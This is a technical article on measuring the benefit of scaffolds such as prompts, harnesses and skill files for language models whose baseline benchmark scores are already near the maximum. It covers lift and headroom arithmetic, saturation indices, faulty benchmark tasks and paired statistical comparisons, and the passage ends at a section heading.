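# Measuring what a scaffold adds when the base model already scores near the maximum

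## Scaffolds, baselines and ceilings

A scaffold is anything developers add around a language model to improve its work without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It can range from a one-sentence instruction to a program many thousands of lines long. To find out whether a scaffold is worth having, an evaluator usually runs the model on a set of test problems with and without it and compares the scores. This works well when the model often fails. But when the model alone passes nearly every problem, a scaffold that prevents half of the remaining failures scores almost the same as one that does nothing.

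### Prompts, tools, harnesses and skill files

The simplest scaffold is a prompt, such as an instruction to reason step by step that the developer puts before the user's request. A tool is a program that the model can call. To use a search tool, for example, the model writes a query in a fixed format, other software runs the search, and the results come back as text. A harness is the program that runs the model in a loop, passes its requests to the tools, returns the results and decides when to stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, is a harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model together with its harness.

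Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" as another word for the harness. The wider sense, which also covers a sentence of instruction, has an advantage for measurement because the same comparison and arithmetic apply to both.

A skill file is a package of written instructions for one kind of task, which an agent can load when it needs them. According to Agent Skills, the open standard for the format, a skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md, with a name, a description and the instructions themselves. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) works through a skill for handling PDF documents, which an agent loads in stages:

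1. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model sees before any request.
2. A user asks for help with a PDF. The request fits the skill's description, so the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md.
3. SKILL.md points to a second file, forms.md, with instructions for filling in forms. The agent opens it only if the job involves a form.
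4. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the form's fields. The agent can run it without reading either the script or the PDF into the model's context, the text that the model has in view.

This design saves space, but it also means that the agent may never use an installed skill. If the description does not seem to fit the request, the agent does the job much as it would have without the skill, and a test of the skill then compares the model with itself. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lists this first among the ways a well-written skill can fail at run time.

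### Baseline, lift and headroom

A task is a problem with defined inputs and a defined success criterion, and a suite is a collection of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding suites, has 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task comes from a resolved issue in an open-source Python project. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and must change the code to fix the issue. Tests that the model never sees then check the change. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that nothing else broke. The model passes the task only if every test passes.

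The baseline is the same model's score on the same tasks in the same harness, without the scaffold under test. If the scaffold is itself a harness, the baseline has to use a plainer one. Lift is the score with the scaffold minus the baseline. Headroom is the highest attainable score minus the baseline, so lift cannot exceed it.

If a scaffold halves the error rate, a model that passes 50 of 100 tasks without it will pass 75 with it, a lift of 25 percentage points. A model that already passes 96 will pass 98, a lift of 2 points, although the scaffold prevents the same share of failures.

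| Baseline | Failures per 100 tasks | Failures after halving | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 points |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 10 points |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 5 points |
| 96% | 4 | 2 | 2 points |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 points |

If the highest attainable score is 100% and the scaffold prevents a share *r* of the failures, the lift is *r* × (100% − baseline). The scaffold prevents the same share of failures in every row of the table, so the lift differs only because the baseline does. The two-point lift at a 96% baseline can matter a great deal, since a firm that gives the model 10,000 such tasks a month will have 200 failures instead of 400. But in an evaluation with 100 tasks, the same lift changes only two results, and a second run of the bare model could easily differ from the first by as much because model outputs vary between runs.

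This shrinking of measurable lift near the top of the scale is the ceiling effect. It hides improvements but not harm. A scaffold that breaks one in ten of the tasks the model passed without it would lower the score from 96% to about 86%, which is easy to notice. Anthropic advises developers to keep suites with pass rates near 100% as regression tests, because any drop in the score is then a sign that something has broken.

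Real measurements also show smaller lifts at higher baselines. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) presents SkillAudit, a system that takes a skill file, generates tasks from it and runs an agent on each task with and without the skill. Its developers tested 226 public skills in six configurations, each pairing one model with one harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in the Codex harness met 63.0% of the graders' checks without skills, and the skills added 24.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code met 79.9% without skills, and the skills added 16.4 points. Across the six configurations, the correlation between baseline and lift was −0.90.

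That correlation does not show why a lift is small. The scores may have had no room to rise, or the stronger model may already have known the information in the skill, which would make the skill less useful. The halved-error arithmetic offers a rough check. If the skills were becoming less useful, they should prevent a smaller share of failures as the baseline rises. They prevented about 67% of failures for GPT-5.1 and about 82% for Sonnet 4.6, and the other four configurations show no decline either. This is thin evidence because each condition was run only once, but it fits the first explanation better than the second.

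A suite is saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best systems. Anthropic uses a stricter definition, under which a suite is saturated when an agent passes every solvable task, and there are also formal measures. A suite that is saturated for the strongest models can still distinguish weaker ones well, because how informative a task is depends on its difficulty relative to the ability of the system attempting it.

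### Three questions behind one score

If a model with a new skill file scores 98%, people will read that number as an answer to at least three questions: whether the system is good, whether the scaffold helps this model on these tasks, and whether it would help on the tasks it will be used for in practice.

The plain score is evidence of how good the system is if the suite and the grading are sound, but often they aren't. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a suite about reproducing published research. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and couldn't be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less constrained scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because both changes were made together, we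 can't tell from the two scores how much of the 53-point gain came from the scaffold.

An evaluator needs the baseline, the score without the scaffold, to learn whether the scaffold helps a particular model on particular tasks. Kevin and colleagues point out that an absolute score depends on the agent's strength and the judge's leniency as well as the skill's quality. They tested 58 skills from production use in 947 pairs of runs, with and without the skill. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.746 with a skill and 0.533 without one, and the skill made the result worse in 87 pairs. They also varied the model while keeping the Codex harness fixed. With GPT-5.5, the baseline rose sharply and the skill added less, but the score with the skill stayed high, so that score alone would not have shown the smaller gain.

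Even an accurately measured lift may be a poor guide to how useful a skill is in practice. A skill for filling in PDF forms would probably show no lift on SWE-bench Verified, but that result should not matter to an office that fills in forms all day. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* makes this its main objection to fixed suites, so SkillAudit builds its tasks from the skill itself. However, those tasks favour the skill because they target what it offers and the bare agent lacks, so the resulting lift is likely to overstate the gain in everyday work.

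Lift depends on the workspace as well as the tasks. Kevin and colleagues present it as a skill's contribution in one declared workspace, not as a fixed property of the skill. When they varied the number of skills the agent could see in a stress test, average lift stayed between 0.133 and 0.149 with 1 to 20 skills visible. With 50 visible, the pass rate with the skill fell to 55%, and the average run took 1,290 seconds, compared with 258 seconds with a single skill. A developer who tests a skill in an empty workspace therefore hasn't measured its lift in a crowded one.

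An unsuitable test suite can also hide a gain that users would notice. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by a new model, Opus 4.5, because its tests consisted of coding problems that a model answers in one go. The model had improved on longer, more complex tasks, and Qodo built new tests to measure that improvement. Tests like the original ones would also hide the gain from a scaffold that helps mainly on long tasks.

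### Why the question has become pressing

Until recently, few evaluators of coding agents had to worry about ceilings. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to above 80% on SWE-bench Verified in one year. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores from Anthropic's documents of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. At 95.0%, a model fails 25 of the 500 tasks, so a scaffold that halved its errors would add 2.5 points. Those models are no longer the newest, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9.

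It is also unclear how much of the remaining 5% is attainable. OpenAI audited 138 of the suite's tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and judged that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Some tests, for example, require a function name that the problem statement never mentions. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. Fable 5 scores well above that, and because it failed only 25 tasks in all, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. A model may be able to pass such tasks because it has seen them in training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, evidently from its training data. Such exposure raises the baseline and leaves less room for improvement, without making the model any better at new work.

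A second case shows that a near-perfect baseline can depend heavily on the set-up. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a suite of graduate-level science questions, in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. Fable 5 refuses some questions in sensitive fields, and the set-up passed these on to Opus 4.8. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%. The rule that hands refused questions to another model is itself a scaffold, and it added almost 38 points. It leaves very little headroom for testing a further scaffold, but an evaluator can recover a great deal by switching it off.

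Harder suites exist, but they do not stay hard for long. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, in the same June table. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the suite.

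Meanwhile, the number of public skills, a type of scaffold, grew from dozens in late 2025 to hundreds of thousands by mid-2026, according to *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment*, and most people choose among them by star counts, download figures and their creators' claims. A skill that doesn't help still uses compute. For GPT-5.4 in Codex, the skills in that study lengthened the average run by roughly 13% and increased the input the model had to process by roughly 24%.

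Old scaffolds can also make new models perform worse. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes guidance for Fable 5 which says that prompts and skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive, and recommends updating or removing them if the model does better by default. To follow that advice, a developer has to compare the model with and without each old scaffold, often on test suites where the bare model already scores near the maximum.

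## Checking whether a test suite can still show a gain

Before testing a scaffold, an evaluator needs to know how much room the suite leaves for improvement. They can find out by running the bare model on the whole suite several times and recording how often it passes each task. The tasks then fall into three groups: those the model always passes, those it sometimes passes and those it never passes. Only the last two groups can show an improvement.

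### Sorting tasks by repeated runs

A single run cannot separate the groups, because many of the results depend on chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each set-up. Within a set-up, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2, one of the models, passed 63.5% of the tasks in an average run. Over five runs, it passes 49.1% of the tasks every time and 76.2% at least once, so about 27% pass in some runs and fail in others. A single run would record each of those only as a pass or a failure.

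An invented example shows how the groups translate into headroom. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks ten times each, with these results:

| Group | Tasks | Average pass rate | Most the score can rise | Most the score can fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passed | 90 | 100% | 0 points | 90 points |
| Sometimes passed | 7 | 60% | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Never passed | 3 | 0% | 3 points | 0 points |

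The baseline is 94.2%, so a scaffold can add at most 5.8 points. About half of those points are in the seven tasks that the model passes only some of the time. A scaffold that only makes the model more careful might help on these, but so might a second attempt without a scaffold. On the three tasks the model never passes, a scaffold would probably have to supply something the model lacks, unless the tasks are faulty.

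The labels "always" and "never" describe only the runs so far. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran an unchanged coding agent, built on a small model, eight times on 128 tasks. It passed 10 tasks every time, 35 sometimes and 83 never. But an agent with a 10% chance of passing a task on each run has a 43% chance of failing all eight (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), and one with a 90% chance is equally likely to pass all eight. The evaluator should therefore keep each task's pass rate and number of runs along with its label.

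Published scores cannot replace these runs. As Conn points out in *DeltaSelect* (2026), they may come from a different harness, which can change how much room is left for a gain. On the command-line suite Terminal-Bench 2.1, changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Opus 4.7's by 2.8, with the model and its reasoning setting held fixed. For a model near the maximum score, a shift of that size could be most of the room left.

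### Why an always-passed task can reveal only harm

If the bare model passes a task every time, a scaffold can only match or lower that result. More generally, if the model's true pass rate on a task is *p*, a scaffold can raise it by at most 1 − *p* and lower it by at most *p*. At a pass rate of 98%, a scaffold can add at most 2 percentage points but could subtract as many as 98.

*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 software tasks, each run once with a matching skill file and once without. Each task's score was the share of its unit tests that the finished code passed. On the 37 tasks that scored at least 90% without the skill file, adding it lowered the average by 0.5 points. On the 10 tasks with baselines between 50% and 90%, it raised the average by 3.6 points. Scores on the other two tasks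 did not change, and the average over all 49 rose by 0.3 points.

That entire 0.5-point fall came from one task, which dropped 20 points from a perfect baseline. The other 36 gained next to nothing, although the skills clearly affected the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues used detection rules to compare the logs of the paired runs, and found about 11 signs of a skill's influence per task in the high-baseline group, slightly more than in the middle group. An evaluator who looked only at the high-baseline tasks would conclude from a single task's result that the skills do slight damage.

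Chance can also make a scaffold look harmful. Suppose 90 tasks each have a true pass rate of 98%. After five runs, about 81 of them will have a perfect record. If the evaluator runs those 81 once more, one or two will probably fail even though nothing has changed. A scaffold that does nothing would therefore look slightly harmful if its run were compared with the old perfect record. Running the baseline again alongside the scaffold avoids this error. Tasks that the model has never passed can make a useless scaffold look helpful, which matters when an evaluator builds a harder suite out of past failures.

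### What 100 passes out of 100 still allow

A model that passes all 100 tasks in a suite may still sometimes fail on similar work. If its true failure rate is *f*, and the tasks are independent draws from the kind of work that matters, its chance of passing all 100 is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 3%, that chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model with a failure rate much above 3% is therefore unlikely to get a perfect score, but any rate below 3% remains plausible.

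Under the rule of three, after *n* passes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 500 tasks the limit is 0.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks.

If the bare model gets a perfect score on 100 test tasks, the firm with 10,000 tasks a month could still have as many as 300 failures a month, and the suite could not show the benefit of a scaffold that prevented them all. A bare model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of a perfect score, in which case the measured lift cannot be above zero.

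Running the same 100 tasks ten times shows how reliably the model passes those tasks, but provides little information about tasks outside the suite. It is therefore not a substitute for running 1,000 different tasks. The rule also applies to repeated runs of a single task, so an evaluator needs about 30 runs to be fairly sure of seeing at least one failure on a task that the model fails 10% of the time.

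### Reading saturation from published scores

Repeated runs cost money, so an evaluator choosing between suites may want to look at published scores first. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a saturation index for this. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone might produce. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are their scores, as fractions, and *n* is the number of tasks, the calculation has three steps:

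1. Estimate the uncertainty of the gap: *SE* = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*].
2. Divide the gap by that uncertainty: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*.
3. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

An index near 1 means the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. On MATH-500, a suite of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. That gap of 1 point, with an uncertainty of 3.4 points, gives *R* ≈ 0.30 and *S* ≈ 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call an *S* of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. Of the 60 language-model suites they examined, 15 were high and 14 were very high. Older suites and those with fewer tasks tended to have higher index values.

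Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of *n* in the first step, where sampling theory would call for *n* itself, to stop the largest suites from dominating the comparison. With *n* instead, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 to about 0.14, which counts as low. Across the 60 suites, this change leaves the ranking much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the suites stay in the same class. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank suites, but the count of 29 depends heavily on how the index is defined.

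Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation. The top models are indistinguishable in both cases, but their scores are close to the highest attainable score in a saturated suite and well below it in a stagnated one. The formula has no term for the ceiling, so the evaluator also has to look at the scores. LiveBench, a suite that its makers update regularly, has an index of 0.99, but its top models score only about 79%. Stagnation can end when a better method arrives. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle suite ARC-AGI as an example. The distinction matters when testing a scaffold because a stagnated suite still has room for a gain, and the scaffold might produce it.

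SWE-bench Verified appeared to have stagnated in this sense by the end of 2025, when the two leading entries on its public leaderboard had each passed 396 of the 500 tasks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the leaderboard's task-by-task results to compare adjacent entries in the top 30. Their statistical test considered only the tasks that one entry passed and the other failed. None of the 29 pairs showed a reliable difference. On the suite's larger Test split, which has 2,294 tasks, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs showed one.

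The size of the Test split is only part of the reason. Its 24 entries also ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the typical gap between neighbours was 42 tasks, compared with one task on Verified. Many neighbours on Verified may be equally good, so an evaluator needs to know how large a gap the comparison could detect. The typical pair on Verified disagreed on 61 tasks, and by Liu and colleagues' formula one entry would need a lead of about 16 tasks, or 3 points, to be distinguishable from the other. A 1-point gain from a scaffold would go undetected in such a comparison, even with more than 20 points of headroom.

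Liu and colleagues also measure a suite's effective size, which is the number of tasks that some of the compared systems pass and others fail. Across all 134 entries on Verified, 94% of the tasks meet this definition. For the top ten entries, the effective size is 164 tasks, because all ten pass 285 of the tasks and all ten fail 51. For the top two, it is only 36. Effective size therefore depends on which systems are compared. When a model is compared with and without a scaffold, the effective size is the number of tasks on which the two conditions give different results.

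Removing the uninformative tasks does not make a gain easier to detect. Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 on the 209 tasks that separated the top 20. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the statistical test still could not distinguish any of the 29 pairs, because the discarded tasks had never affected its result. An evaluator who drops every always-passed task would likewise see a larger lift in percentage points without stronger evidence for it, and would lose the tasks best able to reveal harm.

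### Faulty tasks and the true ceiling

Some of the tasks that a model never passes have faulty tests that nobody could fairly pass. OpenAI audited 138 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that the most common fault, affecting 35.5% of them, was a test that required details of one particular solution. Another 18.8% had tests for functions that the description never mentions. For example, one task came from a change that fixed three separate problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers only one of these problems, but the tests check all three, so a model that does exactly what the description asks will fail.

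Repairing such tasks shows how much they can distort a score. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, agents' pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50%. Before the repairs, an evaluator would have judged these five tasks hard, with plenty of room for a scaffold to help, but most of that room came from the grading. Wrong answer keys have the same effect. When Buchanan and colleagues tried their method on tasks from other suites, a manual check found an incorrect reference answer in the biology suite LAB-Bench.

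Faulty tests can also raise scores. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro found tasks whose tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the suite's tasks. A model may pass such a task every time while sometimes leaving the work unfinished, so a scaffold that made it finish the work would not raise the score.

Failures caused by time limits can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, more than half of the failed attempts on the repaired suite ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another under the normal limits, but most of that gap closed when the limits were 32 times as long. The evaluator should set the time limit before counting the groups, since a longer one may move many tasks from "never" to "sometimes" without any scaffold.

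To estimate the highest attainable score, the evaluator can start with the never-passed tasks, which will usually be few if the baseline is high. For each task, the reference solution should pass and an empty answer should fail. If both checks succeed, someone still has to read the model's failed attempts and judge whether they satisfy the instructions as written. In a large suite, statistical methods can suggest where to look. In the invented example above, if all three never-passed tasks were faulty, the highest attainable score would be 97% and the headroom would shrink from 5.8 points to 2.8.

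### SWE-Bench Pro V2: a repaired suite near its ceiling

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of repair to SWE-Bench Pro, repairing or removing 480 of its 731 public tasks and keeping 642. When an engineer corrected a task's instructions after a reported fault, a second engineer who had not seen the original solved the task from the new text alone. The correction was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, about listing the applications installed on a Mac, the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No system had passed it, but all five systems in a later comparison did once the instructions said to drop the ending. Every system tried on the old version had failed 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions were later repaired, and the strongest systems now all pass 15 of those 18.

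At least one leading system solves each of the 642 tasks, so every task is solvable. But the repairs have also left little room for improvement. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passes 99.4% of the tasks and fails only four, so a perfect scaffold could add 0.6 points for that system. The saturation index for the five best systems on the suite is just under 0.5, which counts as moderate, because the fifth-best system is almost 4 points behind the first. Since the index describes a group of systems, it doesn't show how much room one particular baseline has to improve, which an evaluator of scaffolds needs to know.

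Dan and colleagues also ran each of three models in three harnesses: mini-swe-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool, and Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points for Kimi K3, which both score around 96%. For Inkling, a weaker model, the gap was 7.5 points.

| Model | Failures in worst harness | Failures in best harness | Difference in score | Reduction in failures |
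|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28 of 642 | 22 of 642 | 0.9 points | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 26 of 642 | 15 of 642 | 1.7 points | 42% |
| Inkling | 102 of 642 | 54 of 642 | 7.5 points | 47% |

The choice of harness may still matter for strong models. In failure counts worked out from the published results, Kimi K3's best harness removed almost as large a share of its failures as Inkling's did, but Kimi K3 had far fewer failures to remove. The evidence for Kimi K3 is weak, since a gap like that would arise by chance about 3% of the time and it was the most striking of six comparisons for the two stronger models. For GLM-5.3, the difference is well within what chance would produce. The results for the stronger models are thus compatible with a harness effect that looks small because scores are near the maximum, and also with no effect at all. The best harness may also differ between models. Liu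 and colleagues found cases on SWE-bench Verified where the better harness for one model was the worse one for another.

Dan and colleagues selected a Hard subset to spread the systems' scores out again. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it across their runs. This produced 54 candidates, and expert review removed three. The systems score from 52.9% to 98.0% on the remaining 51 tasks, compared with 87.2% to 99.4% on the full suite. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash pass the same number of the other 591 tasks, but on the Hard subset Astra passes 46 and Gemini 30. The subset may be easier than the selection rule suggests, because selecting tasks by failure includes some that the models failed only by chance, and because engineers edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after the selection.

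The subset also makes the harness differences look larger. Kimi K3's best and worst harnesses are 7.8 points apart on it, compared with 1.7 on the full suite. But 7.8 points is only 4 of the 51 tasks, while the gap on the full suite is 11 tasks. An evaluator who ran only the Hard subset would miss the other seven, which are among the 591 easier tasks.

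## Comparing the same tasks with and without the scaffold

Once an evaluator has a task suite that leaves room for improvement, the standard way to test the scaffold is a paired comparison. The agent attempts every task both with and without the scaffold, and the evaluator compares the two results for each task. Because a task's difficulty affects both results, it largely cancels out of the difference.

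### Changing only the scaffold

A paired comparison has five steps:

1. Before any run, fix the tasks, the number of runs, the time and token limits, the treatment of crashed runs and the statistical test.
2. For each task, make two copies of the same starting environment. Delete any skill or instruction files that are not part of the design.
3. Add the scaffold to one copy. Keep the model version, harness, tools, request and limits the same in both.
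4. Run the two copies in random order at about the same time, with no memory or cached answers passing between them.
5. Grade both results with the same grader. If the grader is a person or a model, hide which result came from the scaffold.

Reusing an old baseline would halve the number of runs, but it can make a useless scaffold look helpful if the provider has improved the model since. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) reports simulations in which a skill with no effect was compared with a baseline stored before such an improvement. The useless skill passed every statistical rule tested in 65% to 99% of simulations. Under several of those rules, no more than about 5% of useless skills pass when the runs with and without the skill are done at the same time.

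Differences in tools can also confound a comparison. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harness designs on a suite of general-assistant questions. Two of them plan before acting, and the third, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. But ReAct kept a web browser from an earlier implementation, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. A gap in scores between ReAct and the others could therefore come from the planning or from the tools.

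The same study shows why the rule for crashed runs matters. A software defect caused many runs to fail, mostly under the two planning designs. On the harder questions, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst designs was 14 points when crashes counted as wrong answers and 28 points when the affected runs were left out. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could pick the lift they preferred.

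Even when runs with and without the scaffold have the same limits, the measured gain may depend on how tight those limits are. Chettupalli and Dingari wrote a skill with deliberately wrong shortcuts for two kinds of mathematics problem. The model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 5.7 points higher with the skill over 600 problems, a difference too small to establish a gain. The model hit its 16,000-token limit in 35% of answers without the skill and in 1% with it. Under a higher limit, the skill might well have lowered the score.

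Comparing the baseline with itself is a useful check before testing the scaffold. The evaluator runs the bare model in both conditions and applies the full analysis, which should find no reliable difference. If null tests like this show differences much more often than expected by chance, something is wrong with the set-up or the error bars. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

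### Forced loading, decoys and control texts

An evaluator testing a skill file has to decide whether to make the agent load it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) loads each skill with the harness's own command, which measures the effect of its content once the agent has read it. If the agent chooses for itself, the test also measures whether it finds the skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) runs each task with no skill, with relevant skills selected by a person, and with a library from which the harness chooses. The request never names a skill, since that would reveal which one to choose.

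The results can differ widely. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times on each of 84 tasks, using skills written for those tasks:

| Condition | Pass rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.4% | – |
| Agent told to load the skills | 55.4% | 20.0 points |
| Agent decides whether to load them | 51.2% | 15.8 points |
| Agent decides, with distracting skills present | 43.5% | 8.1 points |

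When the agent chose which skills to load, it loaded all the relevant ones in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when distracting skills were present. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), an agent on the τ³-bench suite never loaded the starting skill in 75 runs. The evaluator should therefore report how often the agent loaded the skill, but keep the runs in which it didn't. The agent may load a skill mainly on tasks it finds difficult, so if those runs were dropped, the rest would not be comparable with the full baseline.

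Telling the agent to use skills further changes the scaffold. *Skill Roulette* (2026) tests instructions of increasing strength, from "Use skills where relevant" to naming the skill, and counts how often the agent loads an irrelevant skill. If real users' requests won't contain such an instruction, the result with forced loading is best read as an estimate of what the skills' content could contribute.

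The no-skills baseline in the table also had no distracting skills, so the 8.1 points combine the benefit of the useful skills with any harm from the distracting ones. ACES, the NVIDIA system for testing skills that Kevin and colleagues describe, avoids this by putting the same decoy skills in both conditions and adding or removing only the skill under test. For example, someone testing a skill for the version-control program Git might use decoys for debugging an interface, sorting logs, checking configuration files and planning releases. Skills that the tested skill depends on also stay in both conditions.

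Kevin and colleagues give another reason for decoys. With an empty baseline, adding a skill gives the agent both the skill's instructions and a skill to look for. With decoys in both conditions, the agent always has skills to search through, so the lift reflects what this particular skill adds.

ACES tests a skill both alone and in a group. In isolation mode, the workspace contains only the skill under test, and the agent can use it or ignore it. In group mode, the workspace also contains decoy skills, and the agent has to pick the right one. Kevin and colleagues call the group lift minus the isolation lift the routing premium. If a skill adds 20 points alone and 12 in a group, its routing premium is −8 points, and its author should probably make the skill's name and description more distinctive.

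They also treat a premium near zero as a warning sign. This seems too strict, because an agent that always picks the right skill would have about the same lift in both modes. A positive premium is also ambiguous, because decoys that mislead the agent in the baseline would raise the group lift without making the tested skill better.

A skill also makes the model's input longer, which may affect the result regardless of the skill's content. To check for this, an evaluator can add a third condition with a control text of equal length. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) uses instructions for arranging an office-supply station, with the same layout as the real skills and a token count within 1% of theirs. In *SkillCenter* (2026), skills chosen by keyword search never beat three irrelevant skills of matched length. Supplying the right skill directly made a decisive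 difference only where the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

A control text on a related subject may itself raise the score. Chettupalli and Dingari tested a published skill for the Associated Press's news style against general advice on news writing, which stated none of the graded rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 9 of 44 tasks with the general advice and 1 without it. The researchers think the advice led the model to apply conventions it had already learned. A text about office supplies controls for length, while general advice on the same work also controls for this effect. An evaluator testing whether a skill's specific instructions matter would need the general advice as a control, and can expect a smaller lift over it than over an unrelated text.

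### Counting the discordant pairs

On a pass/fail task, both runs can pass, both can fail, the scaffold can fix a task that failed without it, or it can break one that passed without it. If the scaffold fixes *f* of the *N* tasks and breaks *b*, the lift is (*f* − *b*)/*N*. The fixed and broken tasks are the discordant pairs, and only they provide evidence about whether the scaffold helps more often than it hurts.

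If the scaffold has no effect, a discordant pair is as likely to be a break as a fix, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often *f* + *b* fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the two-sided formula, which counts uneven splits in either direction:

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ

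Here *n* is the number of discordant pairs, *m* is the smaller of *f* and *b*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs from *n*. Results above 1 count as 1. The common chi-square approximation is unreliable below about 25 discordant pairs, and evaluations near the ceiling often have fewer.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems. A new method fixes eight of them and breaks one, so the lift is 7/20, or 35 percentage points, and *p* = 2 × (1 + 9)/512 ≈ 0.04. The other 11 problems do not affect the *p*-value.

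On a suite of 500 tasks, small differences in the counts can change the verdict:

| Fixed | Broken | Lift | Exact *p* | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | +1.2 points | 0.11 | just below 0 to +2.4 |
| 6 | 0 | +1.2 points | 0.03 | +0.2 to +2.2 |
| 12 | 2 | +2.0 points | 0.013 | +0.5 to +3.5 |

The intervals use the standard error √(*f* + *b* − (*f* − *b*)²/*N*)/*N*, which is rough with so few discordant pairs. The top two rows have the same lift, but breaks weaken the evidence for it. The number of agreeing pairs still affects the lift. Eight fixes and two breaks on 10,000 tasks would give the same *p*-value but a lift of only 0.06 points.

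The total number of changed results is not evidence of a benefit, because it counts gains and losses alike. In the invented 100-task example from the ceiling check, even two runs of the bare model would disagree on about three tasks by chance. *Instability Floors* (2026) adds that the McNemar test can miss a scaffold that reliably helps on some tasks and harms as many others, because the two effects cancel. Running each task several times can reveal these effects.

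### The fewest tasks that can show an effect

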